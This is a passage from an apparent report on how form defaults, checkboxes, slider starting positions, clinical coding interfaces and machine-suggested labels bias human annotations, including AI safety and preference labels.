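More positive answers are not necessarily more accurate. People may say yes because agreeing is easier, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Smyth and colleagues tested this by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" option to two questions, and the added option did not reduce "yes" answers. Pew asked about experiences that people tend to conceal rather than invent, and concluded that the higher figures were closer to the truth. In a 2023 YouGov experiment, 99% of Americans said yes when asked directly whether they had ever tried water, but only 93% ticked it in a list of drinks. Among adults under 30, 16% left it unticked.

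The water question can detect missed answers but not false ones, since "yes" is correct for everybody. Baillon and colleagues could detect false answers because their list of language terms included four that do not belong to the subject or do not exist, such as "sentence stigma". People who started with a blank form claimed to recognise these 32% of the time. Requiring a yes or no for each harm category could therefore reduce missed harms while adding false alarms. Callegaro and colleagues judged the few studies that had checked answers against the truth to be inconclusive.

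### Checkboxes on a content labelling form

In the tweet experiment mentioned earlier, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023) tested this choice of format on content labels. They randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to one of five forms for labeling the same 3,000 tweets. One form showed "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen, and annotators could select both of the first two. The other four asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, in different sequences. Each form collected three labels per tweet.

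| Form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Select all that apply, on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate questions, range across four forms | 54.4% to 59.0% | 28.2% to 33.5% |

The single screen also changed which tweets people marked as offensive. Majority labels from the other forms agreed more with each other than with those from the single screen.

Annotators had to press a "neither" button to record that a tweet was neither hateful nor offensive. But an annotator who selected only "hate speech" also recorded the tweet as "not offensive", perhaps without considering whether it was. Kern and colleagues suspect that some annotators stopped after one suitable answer. They also suggest that seeing the two labels together may have led annotators to treat them as alternatives, or that the position of the hate speech button may have had an effect. They cannot separate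 these explanations with their data.

Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers that produced a different pattern. Annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when the questions were on a single screen, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% when they were on separate screens. Developers therefore cannot assume that checkboxes lower the count by a fixed amount and correct for them by adding a few points.

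The risk probably grows with the number of categories. A safety form might list violence, self-harm, weapons, privacy and a dozen other harms, and a response can belong to several of them, but finding one is enough for an annotator to feel that the item is dealt with. A response that explains how to stalk someone could go into the dataset as a privacy violation and, because the violence box was left unticked, as free of violence. Pew's results also suggest that vague categories are more affected than concrete ones. In a separate experiment, 78% of people said that "honor and duty are my core values" described them well when asked directly, but only 44% selected it from a list.

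### Why rare categories suffer most

Most items on a safety form are harmless, so errors that look small across the dataset can be large for the items that matter. Take the earlier example, in which 5% of items are unsafe and annotators submit 10% of forms without reading them. For simplicity, suppose that they label everything they read correctly. Out of 2,000 items, 100 are unsafe, and the form determines what happens to the unread ones:

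| Form | Recorded as unsafe | Of these, truly unsafe | Unsafe items recorded as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" preselected | 90 (4.5%) | 90 | 10 |
| "Unsafe" preselected | 290 (14.5%) | 100 | 0 |
| Blank, unread items answered at random | 190 (9.5%) | 95 | 5 |
| Blank, unread items skipped | 90 (5% of answers) | 90 | 0 |

With "safe" preselected, 99.5% of all labels are correct, so a supervisor who checked 100 random items would find half an error on average. Yet a tenth of the unsafe examples are mislabeled as safe, and unsafe examples are often what the developer paid annotators to find.

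Preselecting "unsafe" catches every harmful item but buries it among false alarms. Only about a third of the items recorded as unsafe deserve the label. If q is the true share of unsafe items and k is the share of unread forms, the proportion of "unsafe" labels that are correct is

q / (q + k(1 − q)).

If 10% of safe items are wrongly labeled unsafe and every unsafe item is labeled correctly, 91% of the items labeled unsafe really are unsafe when half of all items are. That share drops to 34% when 5% of items are unsafe, and to 9% when 1% are. False alarms come from safe items, so their number doesn't fall as unsafe items become rarer.

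Asking three people to label each item and taking the majority helps if they skip reading at random. The chance that at least two of the three leave the preset unchanged without reading is 2.8%. With "unsafe" preselected, the dataset would contain about 153 unsafe labels, 100 of them correct. But annotators may all skip the same long or tedious responses, and the majority label would match the preset.

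Rarity can bias labels even without a preset. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) uses experiments in which people classified items after practice, with no further feedback. In one, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either many or few examples of the target. The resulting bias in individual answers could carry over to the crowd's combined answer. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless responses already expects the next one to be harmless, and a preselected "safe" biases their answer the same way.

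### Permission to train on users' chats

Default settings also affect which conversations developers can use for training. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats with its Claude models if they agreed, and showed existing users a notice with the permission switch already on. OpenAI also turned training on by default for consumer ChatGPT plans, with an option to turn it off, but left it off by default for business customers.

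A permission switch changes the mix of people behind the data without changing anybody's label. When sharing is on by default, users who never open the settings menu stay in, while some of those who open it leave. If people who discuss their health or legal problems are more likely to opt out, the developer will have fewer examples of those conversations. The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and others found an average gap of 27 percentage points between opposite defaults. That figure is a more natural guide here than for a rating form because it compares opting in with opting out, though none of the evidence came from chatbot settings.

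### Forms without a default

Requiring an answer on a form with nothing selected prevents annotators from keeping a default, but it doesn't make them read the items. In the table above, when careless annotators click at random on a blank form, half of the "unsafe" labels in the dataset are wrong. That share is higher than with "safe" preselected, although random clicks miss fewer unsafe items. If they always click "safe" instead, the blank form gives the same result as preselecting "safe".

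Letting people skip an item produces cleaner labels, provided that the skipped items resemble the rest. The developer can see the gaps and send those items to someone else, but can't do this when a preset looks like an answer. The drawback is missing data. In *Where Should I Start?*, for instance, sliders with no starting value had relatively more missing answers on 101-point scales than on shorter ones. Compulsory questions avoid the gaps, but Smyth and colleagues warn that repeated error messages may annoy people enough to make them quit.

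Time is the larger drawback for long lists. In the second web survey by Smyth and colleagues, a list took about 9 seconds with checkboxes and 30 with a yes or no for every item. An extra 21 seconds on each of 100,000 lists would add more than 570 hours of work. Annotators who see the same list all day would probably get faster, so the real figure should be lower. Pew decided that the accuracy was worth the extra time and now uses the yes-or-no format in its online surveys whenever possible.

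A "none of these" button is a compromise that takes less work. It distinguishes a form that somebody considered from one that nobody touched, but once an annotator has ticked one harm, the blanks beside the others are as ambiguous as before. A form can also ask a compulsory safe-or-unsafe question first and show the full list of harms only after "unsafe". If 5% of items are unsafe, the long list would appear about once in 20 items. But annotators soon learn that answering "safe" finishes the task. Kern and colleagues cite several survey studies in which people gave false answers to avoid follow-up questions. They found no format clearly best, and suggest using several versions of a form so that the quirks of one do not affect every label.

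## Prefilled fields and ranked code lists in clinical records

Doctors filled in labelling forms long before AI annotators did. After a consultation, a doctor or a specialist coder translates what happened into standard codes, which is called clinical coding. Many countries use ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, for billing and statistics. SNOMED CT is a more comprehensive vocabulary designed for the patient's record.

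Later uses of the codes include billing, performance targets, research, and models that predict heart disease, cancer and diabetes (Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney, 2021, *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*). Like reward models, these predictive models usually learn only from the stored answer.

None of the clinical studies involved AI preference or safety labelling, so their findings apply to it only by analogy. Their advantage is that in many of them, hospitals changed a preset in working software and counted the results.

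### From typed words to a stored code

Hospital Clínic de Barcelona uses a coding tool that Asensio Blasco, Borrat Frigola and colleagues (2025), in *From Admission to Discharge*, describe in detail. It works as follows:

1. The doctor types a health problem in Spanish or Catalan, often in shorthand such as "Diab mel 2" for type 2 diabetes.
2. The software returns up to five SNOMED CT terms, ranked by its confidence in each.
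3. The doctor selects one of them or "none of the above".
4. A selected term goes into the patient's record. If the doctor selects none, the typed text appears in italics until a documentation specialist codes it.

Between April and October 2024, the hospital logged doctors' selections for 117,147 health problems. Doctors chose the first candidate for 54.6% of them, one of candidates 2 to 5 for 24.8%, and none for 20.6%.

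These figures do not measure position bias, because the software is designed to put the best match first. Doctors who read all five candidates carefully would also choose the first one most often. The first candidate may have been right for 54.6% of the problems, with its position influencing nobody, or it may have been right for 45%, with doctors wrongly accepting it for another 9.6%. Asensio Blasco and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully verify whether the selected term matched what the doctor meant.

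The hospital could better measure the effect of list position by shuffling candidates with almost equal confidence scores. Suppose the software rates "chest pain" and "chest discomfort" as equally good matches for a vague entry, and shows each one first half the time. If doctors choose "chest pain" 60% of the time when it is first and 45% when it is second, being listed first raises its selection rate by 15 percentage points. Shuffling only near-ties avoids putting a poor match at the top of a real patient's list, but the result would not show how often doctors accept a first candidate that is plainly wrong.

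The hospital trained its software on diagnoses from primary care, outpatient clinics and pathology. Position bias could also build up over time if a developer retrained such a tool on the terms doctors had picked from its lists, because any advantage of the top position would influence the next ranking.

### Changing the default on an order form

Order forms for drugs and tests provide stronger evidence, because researchers can compare the same form with and without a preset. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in New York to two versions of a prescription form. One version filled in 10 tablets for every new opioid prescription. The other kept the old setting, which was usually 30 tablets or blank. Doctors could change the number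 in either version.

The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 15.8 percentage points at the sites with the new default and by 7.6 points at the other sites, which kept the old form. After adjusting for differences between sites, doctors and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated the effect of the default at 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). A before-and-after comparison would have suggested an effect about twice as large. The effect did not fade over the 18 months of follow-up. It was similar for drugs that previously had no default and those that had a higher one, although only eight of the 44 products in primary care had started without a default.

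Researchers can also rule out a general trend by switching a default on and then off again. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a study that made a platelet count the default order after a blood transfusion. Orders rose from 7% of patients to 59.4%, then fell to 7.5% when the researchers removed the default. All the default studies in the review reported improvements, but the reviewers rated three of them at serious risk of bias.

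Designers can also change a preset by removing items from a menu. In the randomised trial reported in *The effect of a test ordering software intervention*, family doctors ordered less than half as many of the tests removed from their shortcut menu. The new software also marked some tests with green or red dots to show official recommendations, so the shorter menu may not be the only cause of the drop.

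| Change to the form | Measure | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 10 opioid tablets | Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | 38.3% | 54.1% | 28.4% to 36.0% at sites with the old form |
| Platelet count made the default | Patients with a count ordered | 7% | 59.4% | 7.5% after the default was reversed |
| Tests removed from a shortcut menu | Orders per 100 consultations | 31.3 | 13.9 | 33.8 to 30.8 among doctors with the old menu |

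*The effectiveness of interventions to improve laboratory requesting patterns* reports that when one health provider changed its computer order form for three blood tests, requests for them fell by 31% to 41% within a month. Requests for two other tests, which served as a control, barely changed. In another study, removing 26 tests from a checkbox form cut requests for them by 27% after one year but only 19.2% after two, so some of these effects fade.

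Some presets have no measurable effect. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* examines a randomised trial of six software tools, one of which put recommended drugs such as metformin at the top of a list. A pilot at two clinics had improved adherence to a diabetes guideline by about five percentage points, but the full trial found no benefit. The review *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* concludes that such tools improve doctors' documentation more consistently than their orders. Labelling is more like documentation than ordering, but the more consistent improvement in documentation may be due to templates, which the documentation studies used more often.

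### Lists that differ between record systems

Most English general practitioners (GPs) use one of two record systems, SystmOne or EMIS. Both offer a "picking list" when a doctor starts to type the name of a drug, but the lists differ. MacKenna, Curtis and colleagues, in *Suboptimal prescribing behaviour associated with clinical software design features*, found that SystmOne's list included generic drugs tied to a particular manufacturer, which often cost the health service more than the plain generic. Once a doctor had selected one of these, even by accident, SystmOne put it at the top of the list whenever any doctor at the practice prescribed that drug.

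These prescriptions cost an extra £9.5 million in 2018, almost all of it at practices using SystmOne. EMIS did not list the manufacturer-specific versions, and costs at its practices stayed low. Spending fell rapidly after SystmOne's vendor changed the software in February 2019. The vendor had also blocked the affected items and helped practices find existing repeat prescriptions for them, so the fall was not due only to the order of the list. The published prescribing data had recorded these items as ordinary generics. MacKenna and colleagues noticed the problem only because apparently identical prescriptions had different prices.

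EMIS did worse on prescribing safety. It listed the generic version first even when a doctor searched for a brand name. Prescribing generics usually saves money, but under safety guidance, doctors should prescribe the transplant drugs ciclosporin and tacrolimus, and higher doses of the heart drug diltiazem, by brand. In *Impact of Electronic Health Record Interface Design on Unsafe Prescribing*, MacKenna, Bacon and colleagues (2020) compared practices after adjusting for region, deprivation and patients' age and health. The odds of breaching the guidance were about a quarter as high with SystmOne as with EMIS. By default, SystmOne showed no results when doctors searched for these drugs by their generic names.

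Nobody randomly assigned practices to these systems, so each comparison could reflect differences between the doctors who use them. The two comparisons are more convincing together because SystmOne practices did worse on cost and EMIS practices did worse on safety, and in each case the system with the worse result had a list that favoured the wrong item. Doctors who were generally careless in one group of practices would not produce that pattern.

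Diagnoses also vary with the record system, though the cause is harder to identify. In *Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care*, Walker, MacKenna and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 58 million people. Doctors had entered a long COVID code for 53.7 people per 100,000 at practices using the EMIS record system and 20.9 at those using SystmOne, even though EMIS received the codes about two months after their release. EMIS covers most of London, where rates were highest, but its rate exceeded SystmOne's in all nine English regions.

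The mix of codes also differed. "Post-COVID-19 syndrome" made up 74% of the long COVID codes in EMIS and 18% in SystmOne. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain this gap. Walker and colleagues think the interface is the likely cause, but could not establish this even after speaking to both vendors. None of the codes contained the words "long COVID", which may have made them hard to find.

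### Prompts, suggested symptoms and copied diagnoses

A prompt can change the mix of labels without suggesting a particular one. In 2008 an emergency department in Vantaa, Finland, added a pop-up message that asked doctors whether they really wanted to close a visit without a diagnosis code. In *The influence of electronic reminders on recording diagnoses*, Lehto, Pitkälä and colleagues (2021) compared the six years before 2008 with the six years after. The share of visits with a diagnosis rose from about 41% to 86.3%. The study had no control group, but the rate had been flat before the prompt and rose sharply in the first year, and the department paid no bonus for coding.

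Respiratory diseases fell from 25.4% to 12.6% of recorded diagnoses but hardly changed as a share of all visits (10.6% and 10.4%). The most likely explanation is that doctors had already been coding most coughs and colds, and the prompt led them to code other kinds of visit too. Codes for symptoms, such as abdominal pain, rose from 4.7% of visits to 15.9%. Some of these patients probably had no clear diagnosis, but some doctors may have picked a vague code to dismiss the message, and the figures don't show how often each happened.

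Suggestions affect both how many details doctors record and which ones. Kostopoulou and colleagues analysed consultations between 34 GPs and actors playing 12 patients. The GPs entered an average of 2.15 codes per consultation with their usual software, and 12.39 with a tool that suggested possible diagnoses and offered related symptoms to mark as present or absent. The share of codes related to the GP's final diagnosis fell from 78% to 65% with the tool, because the GPs also recorded findings that did not fit that diagnosis. Each patient appeared equally often with and without the tool, but every GP used the usual software first, so practice may have contributed to the difference.

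The low count with the usual software is a problem for anyone who trains a model on such records, because if doctors code a symptom mainly when it supports their diagnosis, the symptom will seem to predict the disease better than it does.

There is little evidence on diagnoses copied forward from earlier visits. A Munich eye hospital replaced paper notes with software that had a list of 50 common diagnoses, a search engine and a button for copying a diagnosis from the previous case. Kortüm, Hirneiß and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of a specific ophthalmological electronic health record on ICD-10 coding*, report that diagnoses per case rose from 1.10 to 1.47 for scheduled patients and from 1.15 to 1.22 for emergency patients. Scheduled patients are more likely to have an earlier diagnosis to copy, so the button may have contributed. But the hospital made these changes all at once,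 and senior doctors also began to take part in coding.

The paper system also had a default, because clerks sometimes entered the code for an eye examination to close a case when the doctor had left out the diagnosis. Use of that code fell by 30% under the new software, although the number of cases rose.

### Payment and patients also change the codes

Someone comparing two record systems, or one system in two different years, can easily mistake a payment incentive for an interface effect. England's Quality and Outcomes Framework pays GPs for meeting targets on certain long-term conditions, including regular reviews. In *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records*, Beaney, Clarke and colleagues (2023) followed 3.1 million patients with newly diagnosed conditions. After the first diagnosis, doctors entered an average of 1.03 further codes a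 year for conditions in the scheme and 0.32 for the others. Some of this gap may exist because the scheme covers conditions that need more follow-up.

All the practices in that study used EMIS, so differences between vendors cannot explain the wide variation between practices. Patients' age, sex, ethnicity and local deprivation were associated with the number of codes, but did not account for this variation. Beaney and colleagues warn that models trained on sequences of codes may represent some people better than others.

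Financial incentives may also outweigh a preset. In *Variation in duration of repeat prescriptions*, MacKenna, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied how often GPs issued 28 days of medicine instead of 56 or 84. The 28-day share was 64% higher at practices that dispense medicines themselves, which typically earn a fee for dispensing, but only 11% higher at practices using the SystmOne record system than at those using EMIS. The small difference between systems does not show that default quantities have little effect, because practices can set their own defaults in either one.

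Professional coders seem less sensitive to who the patient is. In *An online experiment to assess bias in professional medical coding*, Torres, Hessler-Jones and colleagues (2019) asked 586 American coders to rate the level of service in six cases, varying patient details such as race, age, sex, disability or housing. Only four of 30 comparisons differed at the 10% significance level, and about three would be expected by chance. Torres and colleagues credit standard coding protocols for this result, but they did not test whether the protocols also protect against the influence of a preselected code.

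### Applying the findings to safety labels

The default effects in prescribing suggest that presets in a safety form can influence even expert annotators. Annotators probably face similar time pressure. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that a GP needs about 30 seconds to enter one coded item, and *Optimising the use of electronic health records* notes that GPs may use whichever code is easiest to find, even if it is inappropriate, and put the details in free text. An annotator with a long list of harm categories has the same reason to settle for a roughly fitting label. If the form moves frequently used categories to the top, as SystmOne did with drugs, one team's habits could spread to everyone who uses the list. A comment box would at least let a reviewer spot labels that don't match the annotator's own description.

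The sizes of default effects in clinical records do not carry over to feedback interfaces. A doctor may see little difference between prescribing 10 tablets and 12, but a default is much less likely to change how an annotator labels a response with bomb-making instructions. Prescribers are also responsible for what happens to the patient, while annotators rarely see the consequences of a label.

A hospital can audit a diagnosis against test results and the patient's later illness, although the notes may leave out what the patient said. A safety auditor can reread the entire response, but often has only another person's judgement to compare with the label. That judgement is a useful check only if the person making it sees neither the first label nor the same preset. Unlike hospitals, AI developers can show the same response to many annotators and randomly vary the preset without putting a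 patient at risk.

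## Where a slider starts

A standard slider on a web page always has a value. If the designer does not choose a starting position, the browser puts the handle in the middle, so a slider from 0 to 100 that nobody touches records 50. The browser's usual setting for required questions has no effect on a slider, because it already has an answer. To detect whether the annotator used the slider, the designer has to write extra code.

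Long scales also leave little room for each answer. On a track 300 pixels wide, neighbouring points are about 3 pixels apart on a scale from 0 to 100 and 50 pixels apart on a seven-point scale. Annotators cannot easily hit an exact value on the longer scale, and they may leave the handle where it starts if that is close to their answer.

### The main designs

Designers choose where the handle starts and whether people have to move it. QuestionPro, a survey tool, lets them start a numeric slider on the left, in the middle, on the right or at a custom value. Researchers also use random starting points, or hide the handle until someone clicks the track. If the handle is visible, the form can accept an untouched slider, show a warning, or disable the Submit button until the person moves the handle. MeasuringU has used a slider whose handle appeared in the centre but had no value until the user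 moved it.

Some recent studies still start the slider in the middle. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), participants reviewed recordings of their interactions and used a slider to show whether they thought a computer program (0) or a real human (1) was in control. The slider started each session at 0.5, and the score was its average value over time. Someone who hesitated for the first 15 seconds of a minute and then moved the slider to 0.9 would score 0.8, because the hesitation counts as a neutral answer.

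### Experiments on the starting position

In *Where Should I Start?*, Liu and Conrad tested starting positions in four web survey experiments with 3,744, 490, 697 and 902 respondents. On 101-point questions, significantly more people answered exactly 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle began at that value. People's tendency to choose round numbers anyway does not explain why the popular number changed with the starting position.

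On 7- and 21-point scales, the starting position had no significant or consistent effect, possibly because neighbouring positions on a short scale mean clearly different things, so people have more reason to move the handle. A small effect is also harder to detect on a short scale, because many people choose each position anyway. For example, researchers might compare two groups of 500 when 3% of people leave the handle where it starts. If 2% would have chosen the starting value anyway, its share rises by 2.9 percentage points, compared with a typical chance difference of about one point. If 25% would have chosen it, its share rises by only 2.3 points, which is less than the typical chance difference of about 2.8.

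As mentioned earlier, hiding the handle led to more missing answers on 101-point scales. The starting position did not change how difficult or satisfying respondents found the survey, so annotators probably won't complain about a bad starting position.

*Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) reports experiments in two surveys of students at the University of Trento, with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents. The starting position affected answers, and smartphone users appeared more sensitive to it. Displaying the selected number led people to give more rounded scores, though less so on smartphones. The results were inconclusive on anchoring, which would mean that people who moved the handle still stayed too close to its starting point. If an AI developer's annotators mostly use phones in one country and computers in another, the same starting position could make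 the two groups appear to disagree.

Stanford's *Why clicks and movements matter in digital survey responses* reports clearer evidence of a pull toward the starting point, from ten experiments by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav with nearly 23,000 participants. In the first experiment, half the participants dragged a slider and half clicked buttons. Everyone had to deselect a "start" button before each answer, so that both groups began at the same point. Slider users tended to give answers closer to that point. For example, they rated "I am bossy" at 3.77 on average on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with 4.02 for button users. When the slider started on the right instead, people tended to choose answers further to the right.

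Everyone had to move the slider off its starting point, so retention cannot explain these results. But the effect is small. If the button answers show what people would have said without the starting point's pull, and the slider started at 1, then the starting point's weight in the anchoring formula is about 0.08 for the bossiness example, less than half the 0.2 used in the earlier examples.

Brucks and Levav think that people make up their minds while dragging, and that considering the options the handle passes makes them more likely to stop at one of those. Slider users began to respond sooner than button users but took about as long to settle on an answer. A few participants swiped straight to the end of the scale, apparently because they already knew they wanted an extreme answer. If Brucks and Levav are right, clicking directly on the chosen point should weaken the pull, because the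 handle skips the values in between.

### PRISM's rating scale

All of these experiments used survey questions. The closest example in AI preference data is PRISM, whose slider ran from 1 to 100 without showing the numbers. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does not give the handle's starting position in its description of the rating task. The best clue is the cluster of scores at 50 mentioned earlier, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* attributes to untouched sliders. If that explanation is right, the handle started in the middle and participants could submit a rating without moving it.

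An untouched slider could also affect the rest of the conversation. Participants first rated up to four responses from different models, and the interface then continued with the highest-scoring model, choosing at random if scores were tied. Suppose a participant gave three poor responses 20, 30 and 40 and overlooked the fourth. The fourth model would win with the default score of 50 and write every later response in the conversation. If the slider had started at 1, that model would have come last. Three of the six pairwise comparisons would also depend on the untouched slider.

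Even careful participants cannot always place a handle in exactly the same spot. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's prompt received two or more identical responses, usually from related models. (These are not the 44 inconsistent cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected.) The participant's scores for identical responses differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest counting one response as better only if its score is at least 5 to 10 points higher.

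A later experiment supports a threshold of about that size. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), new participants rated PRISM responses on the same kind of hidden scale and then said which one they preferred. Participants who read the responses gave the two scores that were 3.3 points apart on average when they declared a tie, and 41.7 points apart when they chose a winner.

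With gaps that wide, a moderate pull towards the middle would seldom change the result. A weight of 0.2 on the midpoint would reduce a gap of 41.7 points to 33.4, which is still a clear win. It would reduce a gap of 6 points to 4.8, which counts as a tie under a five-point threshold. An untouched slider can do more damage by reversing the preference. If a participant rates one response 80 and overlooks another that they would have given 95, the overlooked response stays at 50 and is recorded as the worse of the two.

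Developers who train on the scores themselves can correct part of the pull by subtracting each participant's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If the starting position pulls all of a person's scores equally strongly, it shifts and shrinks them, and rescaling cancels both changes. Rescaling doesn't correct untouched sliders or a pull that is stronger for some responses than for others. Kirk and colleagues also warn that it can erase real differences, since someone may give low scores because every model serves their community badly. In PRISM, raw and rescaled scores ranked the models in nearly the same order.

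The starting position matters more when its value has a special meaning. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, like the one in PluriHarms, an untouched slider would record "harmless" if the handle started at 0 and moderate harm if it started at 50. If the handle started at 0, a developer who discarded every score of 0 to remove untouched sliders would also lose many sincere judgements that a prompt was harmless.

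### What the alternatives leave behind

Requiring people to move a slider prevents them from submitting its starting value by default. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this requirement in *Scaling Audio-Visual Quality Assessment Dataset via Crowdsourcing* to collect ratings of 1,620 online video clips. The main slider ran from 1 to 5 and started at the far left, and participants had to move it before they could submit. This stopped an unanswered question from being recorded as a 1, but it could not make people pay attention. In a pilot study, many unreliable submissions looked like random ratings around the middle of the scale.

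Yang and colleagues filtered out submissions in which the ratings varied too little or ranked the clips very differently from the group. In the first main round, they kept only 3,750 of 9,840 ratings. This filter would probably miss a mild pull towards the left that affected everyone, because the clips would stay in the same order.

Requiring raters to move the handle can also bias ratings away from the starting value. Someone who agrees with that value may have to drag the handle away and back again, and may settle for a neighbouring value instead. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) avoided this by letting participants confirm the starting value with a click. They rated how natural images looked on a five-point slider, which started at a random point for each image, and could continue only after clicking or moving the handle.

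Many answers were still uninformative. In one task, participants judged whether the lighting on an object matched the rest of the scene. Fukiage excluded 36 of the 52 participants because their ratings did not agree well enough with other people's. The excluded participants rated original images only 0.05 points higher than altered ones, while the remaining participants rated them 1.00 point higher. Some of those excluded may have been careless, but others may have looked closely and not noticed the inconsistency.

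In *Visual Decoding Operators*, Long, Chang and colleagues (2026) removed the slider's starting position to prevent anchoring. Their study asked people to find points on charts, such as the top of a curve. The slider had no handle until participants clicked the track, and they could then adjust it by dragging or with the arrow keys. People can still stay too close to a careless first click, but the designer has not given everyone the same starting point. Liu and Conrad's results suggest that designers using a long scale should either require the click or accept more missing answers.

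| Design | If nobody touches the slider | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in the middle, movement optional | The form records the middle value | Untouched sliders look like average ratings, and other scores may drift towards the middle |
| Starts in the middle, no value until moved | The form records nothing | Scores may drift towards the middle |
| Starts at the far left, movement compulsory | The annotator cannot submit | Scores may drift towards the low end, and the lowest rating may take extra work |
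| Starts at a random point, click compulsory | The annotator cannot submit | Each score may drift towards a different value |
| No handle until the annotator clicks | The form records nothing, or blocks submission | Annotators may skip the question or click carelessly |

### Measuring the pull with random starts

Random starting points let researchers measure the slider's pull, though they do not remove it. In the earlier example, annotators who would give a response 70 on a blank form all record 66, because the slider starts at 50 and the starting point has a weight of 0.2. If the sliders start at random points between 0 and 100 instead, the average is still about 66, but individual scores range from 56 to 76. Annotators whose sliders start further to the right give higher scores, and researchers can calculate the weight from the size of this difference.

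Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, used random starts to correct survey answers. They asked people in the United States and Britain how they understood a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. Participants arranged sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers on the scale seemed to them. Kaiser and Lepinteur assumed that people balance accuracy against the effort of moving a slider, and that both costs grow with the square of the distance. The best compromise is then the anchoring formula, with a weight λ (lambda) that is larger for people who find moving the slider more of an effort. The random starts have no connection with what people intended, so Kaiser and Lepinteur could estimate λ from how closely the final positions followed the starting ones. They then reversed the pull:

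intended position = (final position − λ × starting position) / (1 − λ).

For example, if λ is 0.2, a slider that started at 90 and finished at 66 has an intended position of 60.

Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, this correction raised the average unevenness of the spacing from 0.165 to 0.198, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. Kaiser and Lepinteur concluded that the correction did not materially change their results. The estimate for any one person is noisy because each had only nine sliders. An annotator who rates hundreds of responses would provide much more data.

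Untouched sliders in a feedback form would also affect the estimate. If a share k of ratings come from untouched sliders and the rest follow the anchoring formula, each extra point in the starting position raises the average score by k + (1 − k)w. With k = 0.1 and w = 0.2, the average rises by 0.28, which overstates the effect of 0.2 on people who moved the handle. Developers can separate the two effects if the form records whether the handle moved. Broukhim and colleagues logged slider changes as participants adjusted their ratings.

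Random starts add noise to individual scores. With a weight of 0.2 and starting points spread evenly from 0 to 100, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. Averaging nine annotators' scores reduces it to about 1.9. Broukhim and colleagues also needed roughly nine annotators for fairly reliable average ratings, but preference datasets often have only one judgement per comparison.

Different random starts can reverse a single annotator's close comparison. Suppose the annotator would give response A 60 and response B 65 on a blank form. If A's slider starts at 90 and B's at 10, a weight of 0.2 on the starting point turns the scores into 66 and 54, and A wins. If both sliders start at the same point, B stays ahead wherever that point is. A developer can therefore choose a new random start for each screen and use it for every response on that screen. The start still varies enough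 between screens to estimate the pull.

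## Machine-suggested labels shown before a person judges

Suggested labels, which researchers also call pre-annotations, are labels that a model assigns before a person judges the item. In the usual workflow, an annotator sees the model's label in the form and approves or changes it, and the developer stores the result as human data. Unlike a slider's starting position, a suggested label often gives the annotator information about the response, because the model has already read it and may well be right.

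Annotators can mistakenly accept a wrong suggested label (undercorrection) or reject a right one (overcorrection). The final labels do not show which suggestions annotators checked, as is also true of suggested diagnosis codes in hospitals.

Most experiments on suggested labels come from text analysis, linguistics and data entry, so their results apply to AI feedback only by analogy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying AI feedback itself. Its Google DeepMind researchers asked people to fact-check sentences written by the company's Gemini models.

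### How much suggestions change the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared annotators who saw suggestions with a control group who did not. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Their preprint reports 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. (In the conference version, Schroeder and colleagues give 350 crowdworkers.)

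In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. They selected any of 20 themes that applied, such as "Getting back to normal", and five people labelled each excerpt. The assisted groups saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three formats: a line headed "Suggested tags", the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or coloured highlights on the suggested answers. Schroeder and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from the openly available Llama 3.1 70B and with conversations from Boston.

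Annotators spent longer on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 seconds without them. The assisted forms included an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, which may explain some of the difference. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group.

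The labels themselves changed a great deal. Schroeder and colleagues measured what share of GPT-4's suggested themes the annotators also chose as a group:

| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Annotators leaving suggestions in place cannot explain most of this rise, because two of the three formats only listed the suggestions as text and annotators still had to select each theme themselves. The highlights produced the most unanimous choices (38%).

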